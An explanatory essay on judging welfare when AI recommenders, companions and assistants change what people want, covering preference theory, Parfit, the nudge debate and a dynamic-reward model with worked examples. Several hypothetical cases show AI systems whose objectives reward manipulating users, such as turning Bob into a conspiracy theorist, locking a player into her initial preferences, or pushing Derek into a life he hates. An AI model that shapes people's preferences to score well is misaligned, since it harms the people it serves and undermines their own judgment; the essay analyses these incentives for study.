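# Judging Welfare When AI Systems Change What People Want

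## What is the problem when an AI system changes what people want?

Welfare economics compares policies, markets and institutions by how well off they leave people. Most welfare economists measure how well off someone is by her own preferences, so one outcome is better for her than another if she prefers it. This method works only if her preferences stay the same. A recommender system, a chatbot or an AI companion (a program people talk to for company) can change them. She may prefer X to Y before she uses the system and Y to X afterwards. An economist judging whether the system benefited her then has two answers, one from each set of preferences, and no rule for choosing between them.

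The puzzle is older than AI. In *Well-being and Changing Preferences*, the philosopher Krister Bykvist imagines someone considering marriage who knows that she will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she doesn't. Bykvist describes the task as finding a stable standard of well-being when the preferences that set it are unstable. AI adds a practical difficulty because engineers build these systems to satisfy people's preferences, yet the systems can change the preferences by which people judge them.

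### Preferences, utility and welfare

In the technical sense, a preference is a comparison in which a person prefers X to Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry distinguishes this from a verdict on a single thing ("this is good") and from a claim that X is objectively better than Y. Economists usually also assume that preferences are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Given both assumptions, one can list the outcomes from best to worst, with ties.

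A utility function attaches numbers to that list, giving outcome A a higher number than outcome B exactly when the person prefers A to B. Without further assumptions, only the order of the numbers has meaning, so 3, 2, 1 and 1000, 5, −7 represent the same ranking of three outcomes. Economists call this an ordinal scale, and they adopted it partly because utility was hard to measure. Earlier writers had thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. In the early twentieth century, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure it and argued that social scientists should confine themselves to order.

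Frank Ramsey, and after him John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, later worked out how to recover strength of preference from attitudes to gambles. Suppose someone ranks A above B and B above C, and is indifferent between having B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. Then B is halfway between A and C on her scale. The result is an interval scale, like Celsius temperature. One can compare the sizes of differences, but the zero point and the size of a unit are conventions.

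Some views equate welfare with material conditions such as food, shelter and healthcare, and others with a mental state such as happiness. Welfare economics has mostly used a third view, on which a person has more welfare the more her preferences are satisfied. This view is attractive because economists need not tell people what is good for them. Its defenders know that it needs refining, since people want things out of ignorance and sometimes wish each other harm. They usually respond by counting only some preferences, such as those a person would have after calm deliberation with full information. This helps less with preference change, because a calm and well-informed person can still rank two outcomes one way in March and the other way in September.

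Most welfare economists, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, assume that there is no meaningful way to compare how satisfied different people are. To judge a whole society, they therefore rely on the Pareto criterion, which avoids this comparison. A Pareto improvement is a move that at least one person prefers and nobody disprefers, for a given set of preferences. Under the Pareto criterion, every Pareto improvement makes society better off. An arrangement is Pareto efficient if no further Pareto improvement is possible. The words "for a given set of preferences" usually pass without comment, but they matter because the criterion itself can become ill-defined if a whole population's preferences depend on which outcome comes about.

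The best-known result in welfare economics, the first fundamental theorem, states that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient under certain conditions. These include complete markets and buyers and sellers who take prices as given. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Elija Perrier (2026) points to another condition that textbooks seldom spell out, which is that economists treat preferences as exogenous, or fixed from outside the economy under study. An AI system that steers people's attention or manipulates the setting in which they choose operates inside the economy, so the preferences it changes are not exogenous. Perrier argues that satisfying a preference somebody induced is not equivalent, in welfare terms, to satisfying one a person formed for herself. This is a substantive position that the ordinary theorem neither assumes nor implies.

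### The assumption that preferences stay fixed

In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker gave economists a reason to treat preferences as fixed. They argued that apparent changes of taste, such as those involving addiction, habit, fashion and marketing, are compatible with stable preferences, because people respond to new information, prices and incomes while their underlying tastes stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists then largely stopped studying preference change, but it also gives reasons to doubt that they should have. Formal models in which only beliefs change have to satisfy strong constraints, and some familiar facts are hard to describe without real changes of preference. For example, someone who uses self-restraint to curb an appetite is counting on the appetite being able to change.

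Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to, adopted much the same assumption. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, observe that existing techniques represent a person by one static reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and then train the system to obtain a high score. More recent work questions this assumption. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which of a person's moral preferences an AI system should follow if they shift significantly, and suggests that the answer depends on why they shifted. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and propose that alignment research should focus mainly on how AI systems influence the development of preferences, and only secondarily on satisfying the preferences people already have.

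A preference change is a change in how a person ranks the same fully described outcomes. Some apparent preference changes are only changes in information or circumstances. Someone who switches toothpaste after learning that fluoride prevents cavities has gained information, but she wanted healthy teeth all along. Someone who turns down a second breakfast because she has just eaten is in new circumstances, and she may well have ranked a second breakfast on a full stomach just as low before she ate the first. We can tell these cases from real preference changes by including the relevant facts and circumstances in the description of each outcome and checking whether the ranking still changes. In practice this is difficult. Carroll and colleagues point out that the techniques engineers use to infer what people want also pick up moods, biases and mistaken beliefs, which are very hard to separate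 from tastes. Even with a perfect separation, we would still have to decide which preferences to judge welfare by, so it helps to begin with a case where the separation is clean.

### Ana's example

Ana is an invented user of an AI companion. She can spend her free evenings in four ways: singing in a choir, dividing her time between the choir and a feed of AI-generated entertainment, watching only the feed, or sitting at home bored. Months of conversation with the companion can change how she values these evenings. She knows throughout what each of them is like, and neither the choir nor the feed gets better or worse. The utility functions below represent her ranking of the evenings before the companion's influence (her earlier preferences) and after it (her later preferences).

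| Ana's evenings | Earlier preferences | Later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Choir | 10 | 3 |
| Mixed evenings | 8 | 6 |
| AI-generated feed | 4 | 9 |
| Boredom | 1 | 1 |

Boredom ranks last in both columns, but the order of the other three reverses, from choir, mixed, feed to feed, mixed, choir. Suppose Ana starts with choir evenings and her earlier preferences, and the companion's influence leaves her with feed evenings and her later preferences. She has moved from her best outcome to her third-best by her earlier preferences, but from her third-best to her best by her later ones. Both descriptions are accurate, and no further fact about choirs or feeds would make either one false.

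The difference between Ana's old and new scores has no meaning yet. Her evening used to be worth 10 and is now worth 9, so she seems to have lost a point. But squaring every number in the right-hand column gives 81 for the feed, 36 for mixed evenings, 9 for the choir and 1 for boredom. The ranking is the same, so this is an equally good utility function, and with it Ana seems to have gained 71 points.

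The calculation would still fail with interval scales. Suppose questions about gambles had fixed the relative gaps within each column, so that squaring was no longer allowed. One could still add 5 to every later number without changing the gaps, and Ana's loss of one point would become a gain of four. Perrier faces the same problem when comparing an AI agent's objective with the welfare of the person it acts for, since the difference between the two expresses a real gap only if both are on a common scale. Nothing so far puts Ana's two columns on a common scale. Boredom is given a 1 in both, but that choice of number is arbitrary, and nobody has established that a bored evening is exactly as bad for her after the change as before.

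Where the two rankings agree, they still agree under every legitimate rescaling. Ana ranks each of the other three evenings above boredom both before and after her preferences change. A unanimity criterion, which accepts only what both sets of preferences approve, would therefore favour getting her out of boredom, but it could not choose between the choir and the feed.

### The dynamic-reward model

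Ana's table compares finished outcomes, but an AI system acts step by step, and each step can change both her situation and her preferences. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of this from the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. In that standard model, the world is in some state and the system takes an action. A transition function gives the probabilities of the next state, and a single reward function, which never changes, scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score.

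The dynamic-reward model (in full, a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process) has five parts, written M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the external world, with s for a single state.
- Θ is the set of reward parameters. Each parameter θ stands for a condition the person can be in, including anything that affects how she evaluates what happens.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI system, with a for a single action.
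- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the joint transition function. It gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to condition θ′, if they are now in s and θ and the system takes action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is a family of reward functions, one for each θ. Each of them scores the step from s to s′ by way of action a.

The joint transition function lets an action change the person along with the world. In Ana's case, the state would record how she spends her evenings, θ would be either "earlier" or "later", and an action might be a week of recommending the feed, which can change both the state and θ. The family of reward functions matters more for judging welfare, because every function in it applies to every step. R_earlier therefore still scores the evenings Ana spends in front of the feed after she has lost her earlier preferences.

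Rewards must contain more information than ordinal utilities, which only rank outcomes. Because rewards are added over time and averaged over chance outcomes, their sizes must also be meaningful within each reward function.

Carroll and colleagues call a policy optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total of R_θ over all the steps. They call a parameter reachable if at least one policy gives it some chance of occurring. A dynamic-reward model is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ. If some policy is, preference change poses no problem for evaluation, because that policy is best whichever reachable θ is used to judge it. An ordinary Markov decision process has only one θ, so it can never be ambiguous, and anyone who models a person with a single reward function will not see the problem.

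Their main example involves a man, Bob, and an AI system that can expose him to conspiracy theories. The external state never changes. Bob is either in his natural condition or in an influenced one, in which he believes the theories. At each step the system either influences him, which puts him in the influenced condition for the next step, or does nothing, which returns him to the natural one. The two reward functions are as follows.

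| Whose evaluation | System does nothing | System influences Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Over ten steps, if the system always does nothing, the total is 100 by natural Bob's evaluation and −1,000 by influenced Bob's. If it always influences him, the totals are −1,000 and 1,000 respectively. The best policy is therefore never to influence Bob by natural Bob's evaluation, and always to influence him by influenced Bob's. The model is normatively ambiguous because these two policies differ at every step.

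Each row of the table applies whichever condition Bob is in. Natural Bob wants the system to withhold conspiracy theories even at times when he would have become a believer. Influenced Bob wants to see them even at times when he would have stopped believing. So the two evaluations conflict over the same events. The problem would be much easier if Bob wanted the theories only on days when he believed them, because a system could then adjust to him day by day and do well on both evaluations.

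The ambiguity depends to some extent on the numbers, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. They chose values that a person in each condition could plausibly report if asked to score every possible step. But the ambiguity does not require comparing the two rows. If all of influenced Bob's numbers were multiplied by a thousand, the best policy by his numbers would still be to influence at every step, and the best policy by natural Bob's would still be to do nothing. In this respect the result is more robust than the subtraction in Ana's case, which changed sign under a harmless rescaling.

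### Why adding the preferences to the state settles nothing

A natural engineering reply is to include θ in the state, since Bob's condition is one more fact about the world. The pair (s, θ) becomes the new state, and a single reward function covers all such pairs. The result is an ordinary, unambiguous Markov decision process. Like Stigler and Becker's approach, this finds one stable function underneath the apparent change.

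Carroll and colleagues answer that the reply can mean two things. It may mean that each step should be scored by the preferences the person holds at that step. Suppose Bob starts in his natural condition and the system acts three times. Doing nothing throughout earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Influencing him throughout earns −100 at the first step, when he still objects, and then 100 at each of the next two, after his preferences have changed, for a total of 100. Under this rule, the system should therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. (Over only two steps, it should leave him alone, by 20 to 0.) Someone might defend that conclusion, but it depends on scoring each step by the preferences of the moment and on adding scores across Bob's two conditions as though they shared a unit. Neither decision follows from including θ in the state. Each step also has a θ before it and a θ′ after it, and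 the enlarged description gives no reason to score by θ rather than θ′.

The other reading leaves open how the single reward function should score a step when θ and θ′ disagree, so the reply only restates the original problem in less convenient notation.

A small theorem in the same paper shows that any rule that assigns a total score to each complete course of events, including how the person's preferences change, can be turned into an ordinary Markov decision process. The state records the whole history so far, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the total score. This construction works equally well for a rule based on natural Bob's preferences and one based on influenced Bob's. Because it works for every rule, it gives no reason to prefer one over another, so someone has to choose the rule first.

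A rule that chooses which preferences to trust by looking only at states, actions, transitions and rewards has to treat Bob's case the same as another that many people judge differently. Most people feel that Bob's natural preferences deserve more trust. Carroll and colleagues then describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer that can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana assigns a reward of 10 to being left alone and −100 to being nudged. A nudge makes her energised, and energised Diana assigns −100 to being left alone and 100 to being nudged, even at times when she would be tired and would not want it. The rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's. Yet many people would trust Diana's influenced preferences more, because they think the energised Diana better represents who she wants to be, while others would call the nudging paternalistic.

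One objection is that if Bob and Diana deserve different treatment, some difference between them explains why, and a better model would include it. Carroll and colleagues grant that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but reply that designers are unlikely ever to elicit and write down everything morally relevant. The objection seems correct, but it does not help an engineer who hopes to solve the problem by adding information to the model's state. The model already records which preferences Bob and Diana hold at each moment. It lacks a reason to give some of those preferences authority over the others. One possible reason is that they came first, but favoring earlier preferences would keep Diana sedentary as well as protect Bob from the conspiracy theories.

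## Should outcomes be judged by the earlier preferences?

The simplest way to settle a conflict between earlier and later preferences is to use the earlier ones. By this rule, Ana's companion made her worse off, because the evenings she ends up with rank third by the preferences she had before it influenced her. One attraction of the rule is that the companion didn't shape those preferences. When we judge whether a system served someone well, we should prefer a standard the system couldn't tamper with, because otherwise it could meet the standard by changing it instead of by serving the person.

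The earlier preferences are also the only ones Ana can use to decide whether to consent to the companion's effects, because consent has to come before the act it permits. If she approves afterwards, her approval may just be one of those effects.

Judging by the earlier preferences also denies the companion credit for satisfying wants it created. If it got that credit, a system could do well by finding someone happy with her choir, making her prefer something easy to supply, and then supplying it. This counts as a loss by Ana's earlier preferences, however delighted she is at the end.

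### The Russian nobleman

People sometimes take steps to give their present preferences authority over their later ones. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian, usually called the Russian nobleman by later writers, who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse that consent even if he asks for it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who asks as his corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

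Parfit thinks the wife could plausibly regard herself as still bound by her promise, but he explains why this is unusual. Normally the person who received a promise can release us from it, whatever the promise said. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order to the contrary, but then orders a retreat, they should retreat. We make an exception for someone who begs for the cigarettes he asked us to withhold, because addiction clouds his judgment. The middle-aged Russian has no such impairment, so his wife can refuse him only if she thinks she made her promise to the young man, and that the older man is too different a person to release her from it.

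Carroll and colleagues give a more everyday example. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. An assistant that followed her earlier preferences would refuse, and it could at least point to an instruction she gave about exactly this situation. Ana preferred the choir, but she gave no instruction to hold her to that preference, and neither have most users of AI systems.

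The Russian's case is also about loyalty more than welfare. His wife might be right to keep her promise even if her husband would be better off with the land. As a young man, he was trying to help the peasants, not to secure a good middle age for himself.

### The present-aim theory

A more general argument for the earlier preferences might start from the present-aim theory of rationality, on which what we have most reason to do depends on our aims at the time of acting. Parfit contrasts this with the self-interest theory, on which each of us has most reason to do whatever would make our life as a whole go best.

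Parfit distinguishes three versions of the present-aim theory. On the instrumental version, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil his present desires, whatever those desires are. The deliberative version instead uses the desires he would have, at the time of acting, if he knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and was free from distorting influences. The critical version adds that some desires are irrational in themselves and that others may be rationally required. Parfit imagines a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any agony he will suffer on a future Tuesday. If he would still be indifferent after thinking clearly, his indifference counts under the deliberative version but can be rejected as irrational under the critical one.

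The two theories have different implications when someone can foresee a change in his values. Parfit borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a young man values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. The self-interest theory requires him to give both sets of values equal weight, so he should think twice about signing petitions that might embarrass his more conservative middle-aged self. Parfit finds this indefensible, because the young man would have to give what he now considers worthless the same weight as what he considers justified. On the present-aim theory, he can act on the values he now holds. Ana could likewise turn the companion down before it changes her, because she now thinks evenings in front of the feed are a waste.

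But the present-aim theory supports Ana's earlier preferences only while she still has them. Once she has changed, her present aims are her later ones, and under the theory she should act on those. The theory is also about what people have reason to do, not what is good for them. Parfit holds that any plausible theory of what is good for someone gives equal weight to all the parts of that person's life, and no extra weight to present desires.

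Parfit is quite sceptical about desires that have passed. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He did stop, though he never decided that poetry mattered less. Parfit expects most of us to find it hard to believe that having wanted this for so many years still gave him a strong reason to write poems.

### The initial reward objective

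In the dynamic-reward model, where an AI system's actions can change the reward function that represents a person's preferences, judging by the earlier preferences is easy to write down. If θ₀ is the condition the person is in at the start and H is the number of steps, the system maximizes the expected value of

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ₀(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H).

Carroll and colleagues call this the initial reward objective. The state and the action vary from step to step, but θ₀ stays the same whatever happens to the person.

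Engineers can end up with this objective unintentionally if they learn a fixed reward function from people's feedback before they train the system. If the feedback for a therapy chatbot comes from a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the finished chatbot may encourage those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them.

Ignoring changes in preferences is meant to leave the system with no reason to cause or prevent them, but it only partly succeeds. A change in what someone wants never raises the system's score directly, because the new reward function doesn't appear in the sum. However, people act on what they want, and their actions affect states that do appear in the sum, so the system's score can still depend on how their preferences develop.

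Carroll and colleagues show how judging outcomes by earlier preferences can go wrong in a cooperative cooking game. The player's reward is the change in the game's score, plus θ for each onion she delivers and 1 − θ for each plate. Doing a job makes her like it more, so delivering an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate cuts it in half. Suppose she starts at θ = 0, caring about plates and the score but not about onions. On her way back from an empty corner of the kitchen, she could drop an onion in a pot with almost no extra effort, which would help the score. But θ would then rise to 1/2, and she would prefer a division of labour with more onions and fewer plates, which is a loss under her initial reward function. A robot partner that maximizes the initial reward therefore has an incentive to block her path to the pot.

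Carroll and colleagues call this result reward lock-in. They adapt the term from "value lock-in", which other writers use for advanced AI fixing a whole society's values in place. Reward lock-in means that a system unnaturally keeps one person in a particular condition.

Lock-in is worse when the initial preferences are the product of manipulation. Bob, the man whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, is safe under this objective if he starts in his natural condition, because the system then leaves him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep influencing him at every step. When he occasionally returns to his natural condition by chance, he would object to further influence, but the system still evaluates it by his initial preferences, so it turns him into a conspiracy theorist again. Preferences that predate this system's influence are therefore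 not necessarily trustworthy, since something else may have manipulated them earlier.

### Derek the poet

Carroll and colleagues show that the initial reward objective can lead an AI system to change people's preferences, using an example adapted from Parfit's remarks about poetry. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will find that he hates it.

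The assistant does best by ambitious Derek's reward function if it pushes him into poetry and keeps pushing. This moves him away from the preferences the assistant is trying to satisfy. Once he has changed, he gives his life as a poet a reward of −10 per step, or −1,000 over a hundred steps.

A second example has the same structure. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and this shortfall scores −1 under his initial reward function. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an AI system can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. The result scores 0, a perfect success, under his initial reward function, but −5 under the new one, which includes his anxiety and his disappointment at missing the higher target.

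The objective doesn't limit how bad the outcome can be by Derek's later preferences. If we replaced his −10 with −10,000, the best policy would be the same, because the calculation uses no numbers from his later reward function. This is what Carroll and colleagues mean when they say the objective can be "arbitrarily bad" by the preferences a person has at each moment.

A defender of the earlier preferences could accept the outcome, because Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and now he is one. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the assistant influenced him, but a less convincing reason to keep him writing on the hundredth day, when he no longer has the ambition that was supposed to justify his misery. Carroll and colleagues grant that a person's satisfaction at each moment may be a flawed measure, but they still think it undesirable to keep someone constantly unhappy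 for the sake of a goal he has given up. Parfit's doubts about past desires support this view. If Derek's old ambition gives him no reason to write poems now, it is hard to see why it should give the assistant a reason to make him write them.

### Why relearning the preferences doesn't remove lock-in

An obvious fix is to keep the preferences up to date. At each step t, the system could learn the person's current reward function R_θt, plan as though that function would never change, take one action, and repeat. Carroll and colleagues work out the best policies under this approach for their examples.

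The assistant still pushes Derek into poetry while he is ambitious, but he benefits because it stops when it learns that he hates being a poet.

Bob the believer doesn't benefit from relearning. Whenever the system asks him what he wants, he says more conspiracy theories, and supplying them keeps him giving the same answer. He would return to his natural condition if the system did nothing for one step, but that step would be a mistake by his current preferences. Relearning would help him if some outside event changed his mind first, since the system would then detect the change and leave him alone. But the system largely controls whether his preferences change. Diana, the tired woman on her couch, is stuck in a similar way. She asks her AI trainer to leave her alone, it does, and she is still tired when it asks again.

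Relearning also gives up part of the appeal of the earlier preferences, which is that the system had not shaped them. If the companion changes Ana in January and relearns her preferences in February, the wants it created become the standard for what it does next. Relearning less often would delay this, but it would also hold people to preferences they have outgrown.

Another repair is to judge each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the AI system had done nothing (the inaction baseline). This handles Bob's case better. He would return to his natural condition after one step if left alone, so the system would have to respect his natural preferences from then on. But Derek would stay ambitious without the assistant's influence, so the assistant would still make him a poet. Diana would stay tired, so this repair also rules out the sort of improvement that people might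 want an AI trainer for.

### Where the earlier preferences came from

Ana's parents and friends helped form her earlier preferences, as did advertisers and perhaps other recommender systems. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue more generally that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from their reasons and values. It is therefore unclear why the preferences Ana had on the day she installed the companion should get special authority.

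The best reply is that a baseline can be useful without being perfect. A doctor who injures a patient is still responsible for the injury if the patient was already in poor health. Similarly, we can hold the companion responsible for what it did to Ana, given the preferences she already had, without deciding whether those preferences were ideal. This helps us decide whether the companion deserves credit, but it is less helpful for deciding whether Ana is better off, because that depends partly on how good her earlier preferences were. Using even earlier preferences wouldn't solve this problem. Parfit wanted to be a poet when he was seven, and few people would want an AI system to run their lives by what they wanted at that age.

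A defender might say instead that Ana's later preferences are corrupt. Parfit allows that someone who expects his judgment to decline should give more weight to what he used to value. He mentions poets who make worse and worse selections for successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. But he adds that a person who sees his own change as a decline still believes what he used to believe, even if he cares about it less. Ana may no longer believe what she used to believe once her preferences have changed. An outsider who calls her change a corruption needs a reason other than that her earlier preferences came first, because they would also have come first if the change had been an improvement.

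### Preferences about things one has never tried

Earlier preferences may also concern options that the person has never experienced. Ana's example avoids this problem by assuming that she knows what every evening is like, but real users often lack that knowledge. Someone who has never sung in a choir may rank it below television based on a guess, and it would be odd to give that guess more weight than her opinion after a year of singing.

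A defender can borrow from the deliberative version of the present-aim theory and judge outcomes by the preferences the person would have had beforehand with full information. This works for facts that someone could tell her, such as how long rehearsals last, but not for what she could learn only by singing, because the singing might change her tastes as well as inform them.

A better reply is that earlier preferences can include a willingness to defer to later ones. Parfit considers someone who believes that he will grow wiser with experience. Such a person should give his future values more weight than his present ones, and if he can already predict a particular change of mind, he has in effect made it. A woman who joins a choir to find out whether she likes singing is deferring in this way, so her earlier preferences support judging the outcome by her later opinion. But her willingness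 to learn about choirs doesn't obviously permit whatever else an AI system might do to her tastes along the way. And an initial reward function that contains only her first guess about singing omits her willingness to defer, so a system that maximized it could keep her away from the rehearsals that would have changed her mind.

### Ana's evenings by her earlier preferences

If we judge outcomes by Ana's earlier preferences, her later enthusiasm for the feed doesn't count. By that standard, the companion should have let her keep spending her evenings at the choir, and if she had started with mixed evenings, it should have encouraged her to sing more.

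Whether this is a reasonable way to read her preferences depends on Parfit's distinction between desires that are conditional on their own persistence and desires that are not. I may want to swim when the Moon rises, but only if I still feel like swimming then. In contrast, if I hear a stranger on a train describe her ambitions, I may strongly want her to succeed even though I know I will soon stop wanting this. If Ana wants to spend her evenings singing only for as long as she loves it, her earlier preferences hardly apply to evenings when she no longer does. If she thinks that making music with other people is a better way to live, they apply to those evenings too. The table gives her ranking but doesn't show which kind of desire it reflects. There is no such doubt about Bob, because his natural preferences explicitly cover the times when he believes the theories.

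Suppose Ana's desire is unconditional, and she later replaces her companion with a new one. The new companion starts from her current preferences, which give the feed 9 and the choir 3. If an old friend tries to talk her into returning to the choir, the new companion has a reason to interfere, just as the first would have had a reason to keep her there. Each would be acting on the preferences Ana had when she installed it. To side with the first companion, we would have to explain what was wrong with the way Ana came to prefer the feed. Her earlier preferences only rank evenings, so they can't be the basis for that explanation.

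## Should outcomes be judged by the later preferences?

The companion made Ana better off, judged by her later preferences. She now ranks the feed that fills her evenings first and the choir third. One reason to accept this judgment is that she is the one who now spends her evenings that way. Derek's assistant disregarded the person living with the result when it kept him writing poetry for the sake of an ambition he had lost.

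The later person may also know more. Training an AI adviser on human feedback usually means asking people to rate advice as soon as they receive it. *RLHS* (2025) tests a variant in which raters first see a simulation of the advice's consequences. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, advisers trained this way gave significantly more useful advice and kept users satisfied. Hindsight helped because the raters learned facts. Ana knew from the start what each evening was like, so hindsight teaches her no such facts. The reason to believe her later judgment is that she lives with the outcome.

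### The "as judged by themselves" test

Policymakers faced a similar question in the debate over nudges. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice looks without removing any options, as when a cafeteria lists its healthy dishes first. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew spells this out as a hypothetical test. We imagine that, after the nudge, the person has all the relevant evidence, as much time as she needs, flawless reasoning and no biases such as temptation. The nudge is legitimate if she would then be glad that someone nudged her. Being glad of the choice itself isn't enough, since some people would rather make their own mistakes.

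Many nudges clearly leave people better off by their own judgment. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, describes Edna, a professor who wants to join her university's retirement plan but never gets round to it. When the university starts enrolling its staff automatically, she is very glad. Her preferences are the same before and after, so it makes no difference which we use to judge the outcome.

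Mary is a harder case because she prefers whichever health plan is her default, whether that is the cheap Bronze plan or the expensive, more comprehensive Gold one. Whoever sets the default can truthfully report that she approves of it. Sunstein accepts that the test can't show which plan is better, and that someone has to look into Mary's welfare more directly. He still finds the test useful because it rules out some nudges, such as a cafeteria steering people towards salads they turn out to dislike. But he admits some unease about approval that a nudge has produced, and he quotes the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

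Sunstein was answering the economist Robert Sugden. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes Sugden's rejoinder at length. The rejoinder concerns Thomas, a patient who will have an operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and refuse if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. Sunstein supposed that Thomas would be content either way. Sugden replies that shortly before the operation Thomas might read a website with the opposite emphasis and wish he had chosen differently. His judgment after the nudge depends on framing just as much as his judgment before it. Sugden argues that to say which framing is right, Sunstein has to assume that Thomas has settled "latent" preferences underneath his biases, and Sugden sees no psychological basis for that assumption.

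This is convincing for Thomas, who has no firm view about the operation. Ana's case is difficult because her earlier judgment was stable, and her later one is too if she goes on preferring the feed however anyone describes it.

The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein discussed firm changes of this kind in a 2019 manuscript on transformative experiences, which change a person's values. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), they conclude that the test is indeterminate for decisions about such experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. They think a more direct appeal to welfare may settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether anyone can compare such different lives.

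The test doesn't settle Ana's case either. She would be glad whether the companion left her alone and she sang, or it changed her and she watched the feed. The argument that she has to live with the outcome therefore supports both outcomes, because whichever one occurred, she would have preferences that suit it.

### Being glad afterwards

Pettigrew uses an example called Happy Parent to show that nudges can pass the test when they shouldn't. A man without children is deciding whether to adopt. He would rather remain child-free, but if he adopts, he will love the child so much that he will prefer being a parent.

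| When he is asked | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| After not adopting | 12 | 8 |

Suppose a man doesn't want to adopt, but the government nudges him into it and he is glad afterwards. If we judge the nudge by his later preferences, it was acceptable. Pettigrew thinks this verdict is wrong, because the government steered the man towards something he didn't want, knowing that this would make him want it. He would also have been content not to adopt if the government had left him alone.

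The test doesn't depend on how large the numbers are. If the man valued life as a parent at 5 after adopting, he would still prefer it to a child-free life at 4, and the nudge would still pass. The feeling that a man this happy has little to complain about relies on 128 being so much larger than 12, which plays no part in the test.

The test resembles what the philosopher Elizabeth Harman calls "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning, which people use to make their own decisions. It seems sensible for someone comfortable on the sofa on a winter night to go for a run because he'll be glad afterwards. Harman argues that the same reasoning is sometimes bad, and Pettigrew retells one of her cases. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around the age of forty. If she waits three months, the virus will be gone and a child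 she conceives then won't face that risk. But if she conceives now, she will love the child she has and prefer having that child to having any other, including the healthy one she would have had by waiting. She will therefore be glad she conceived now, but that is a poor reason to do it.

One fault in Deborah's reasoning concerns the child, and a defender of the later preferences could say that this has no bearing on Deborah's own welfare. Another fault is that she will be just as glad of the other child if she waits, and gladness that would follow either choice can't be a reason for one of them. Ana is in the same position as Deborah, but the runner is not, because he will probably wish he had gone if he stays on the sofa. An obvious repair is to ask people both before and after the change, though this has its own difficulties.

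### Real-time and final reward

In the dynamic-reward model, Carroll and colleagues define two objectives that give authority to later preferences. The real-time reward objective scores each step by the preferences the person holds at that step:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H).

The final reward objective scores every step by the preferences she holds at the end, as if she were looking back:

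R_θ_H(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ_H(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_H(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H).

Under real-time reward, an AI system should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist if it has at least three steps to act, even though the rule seems reasonable because it counts each moment as the person experiences it. Over H steps, leaving him alone earns 10H, while influencing him throughout earns 100H − 200, because he objects only to the first step. After the third step, each further step adds 90 to influence's lead. A stronger objection from Bob would only delay this result. If he scored the first step at −1,000,000, influencing him would still earn more over 11,113 steps or more.

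Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result, their Theorem 1, for a simple class of models. The person has two possible reward functions, nothing happens by chance, and an influence action switches her permanently from her original function to the new one. Take the best long-run average reward per step that the system can achieve without ever changing her, scored by her original function. Then take the average it can achieve after changing her, scored by the new function. If the average after the change is higher by some fixed margin, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximizes real-time reward will change her. She objects to the change only once, while the gain from it recurs at every step. (Bob recovers after one step without influence, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the arithmetic is similar.)

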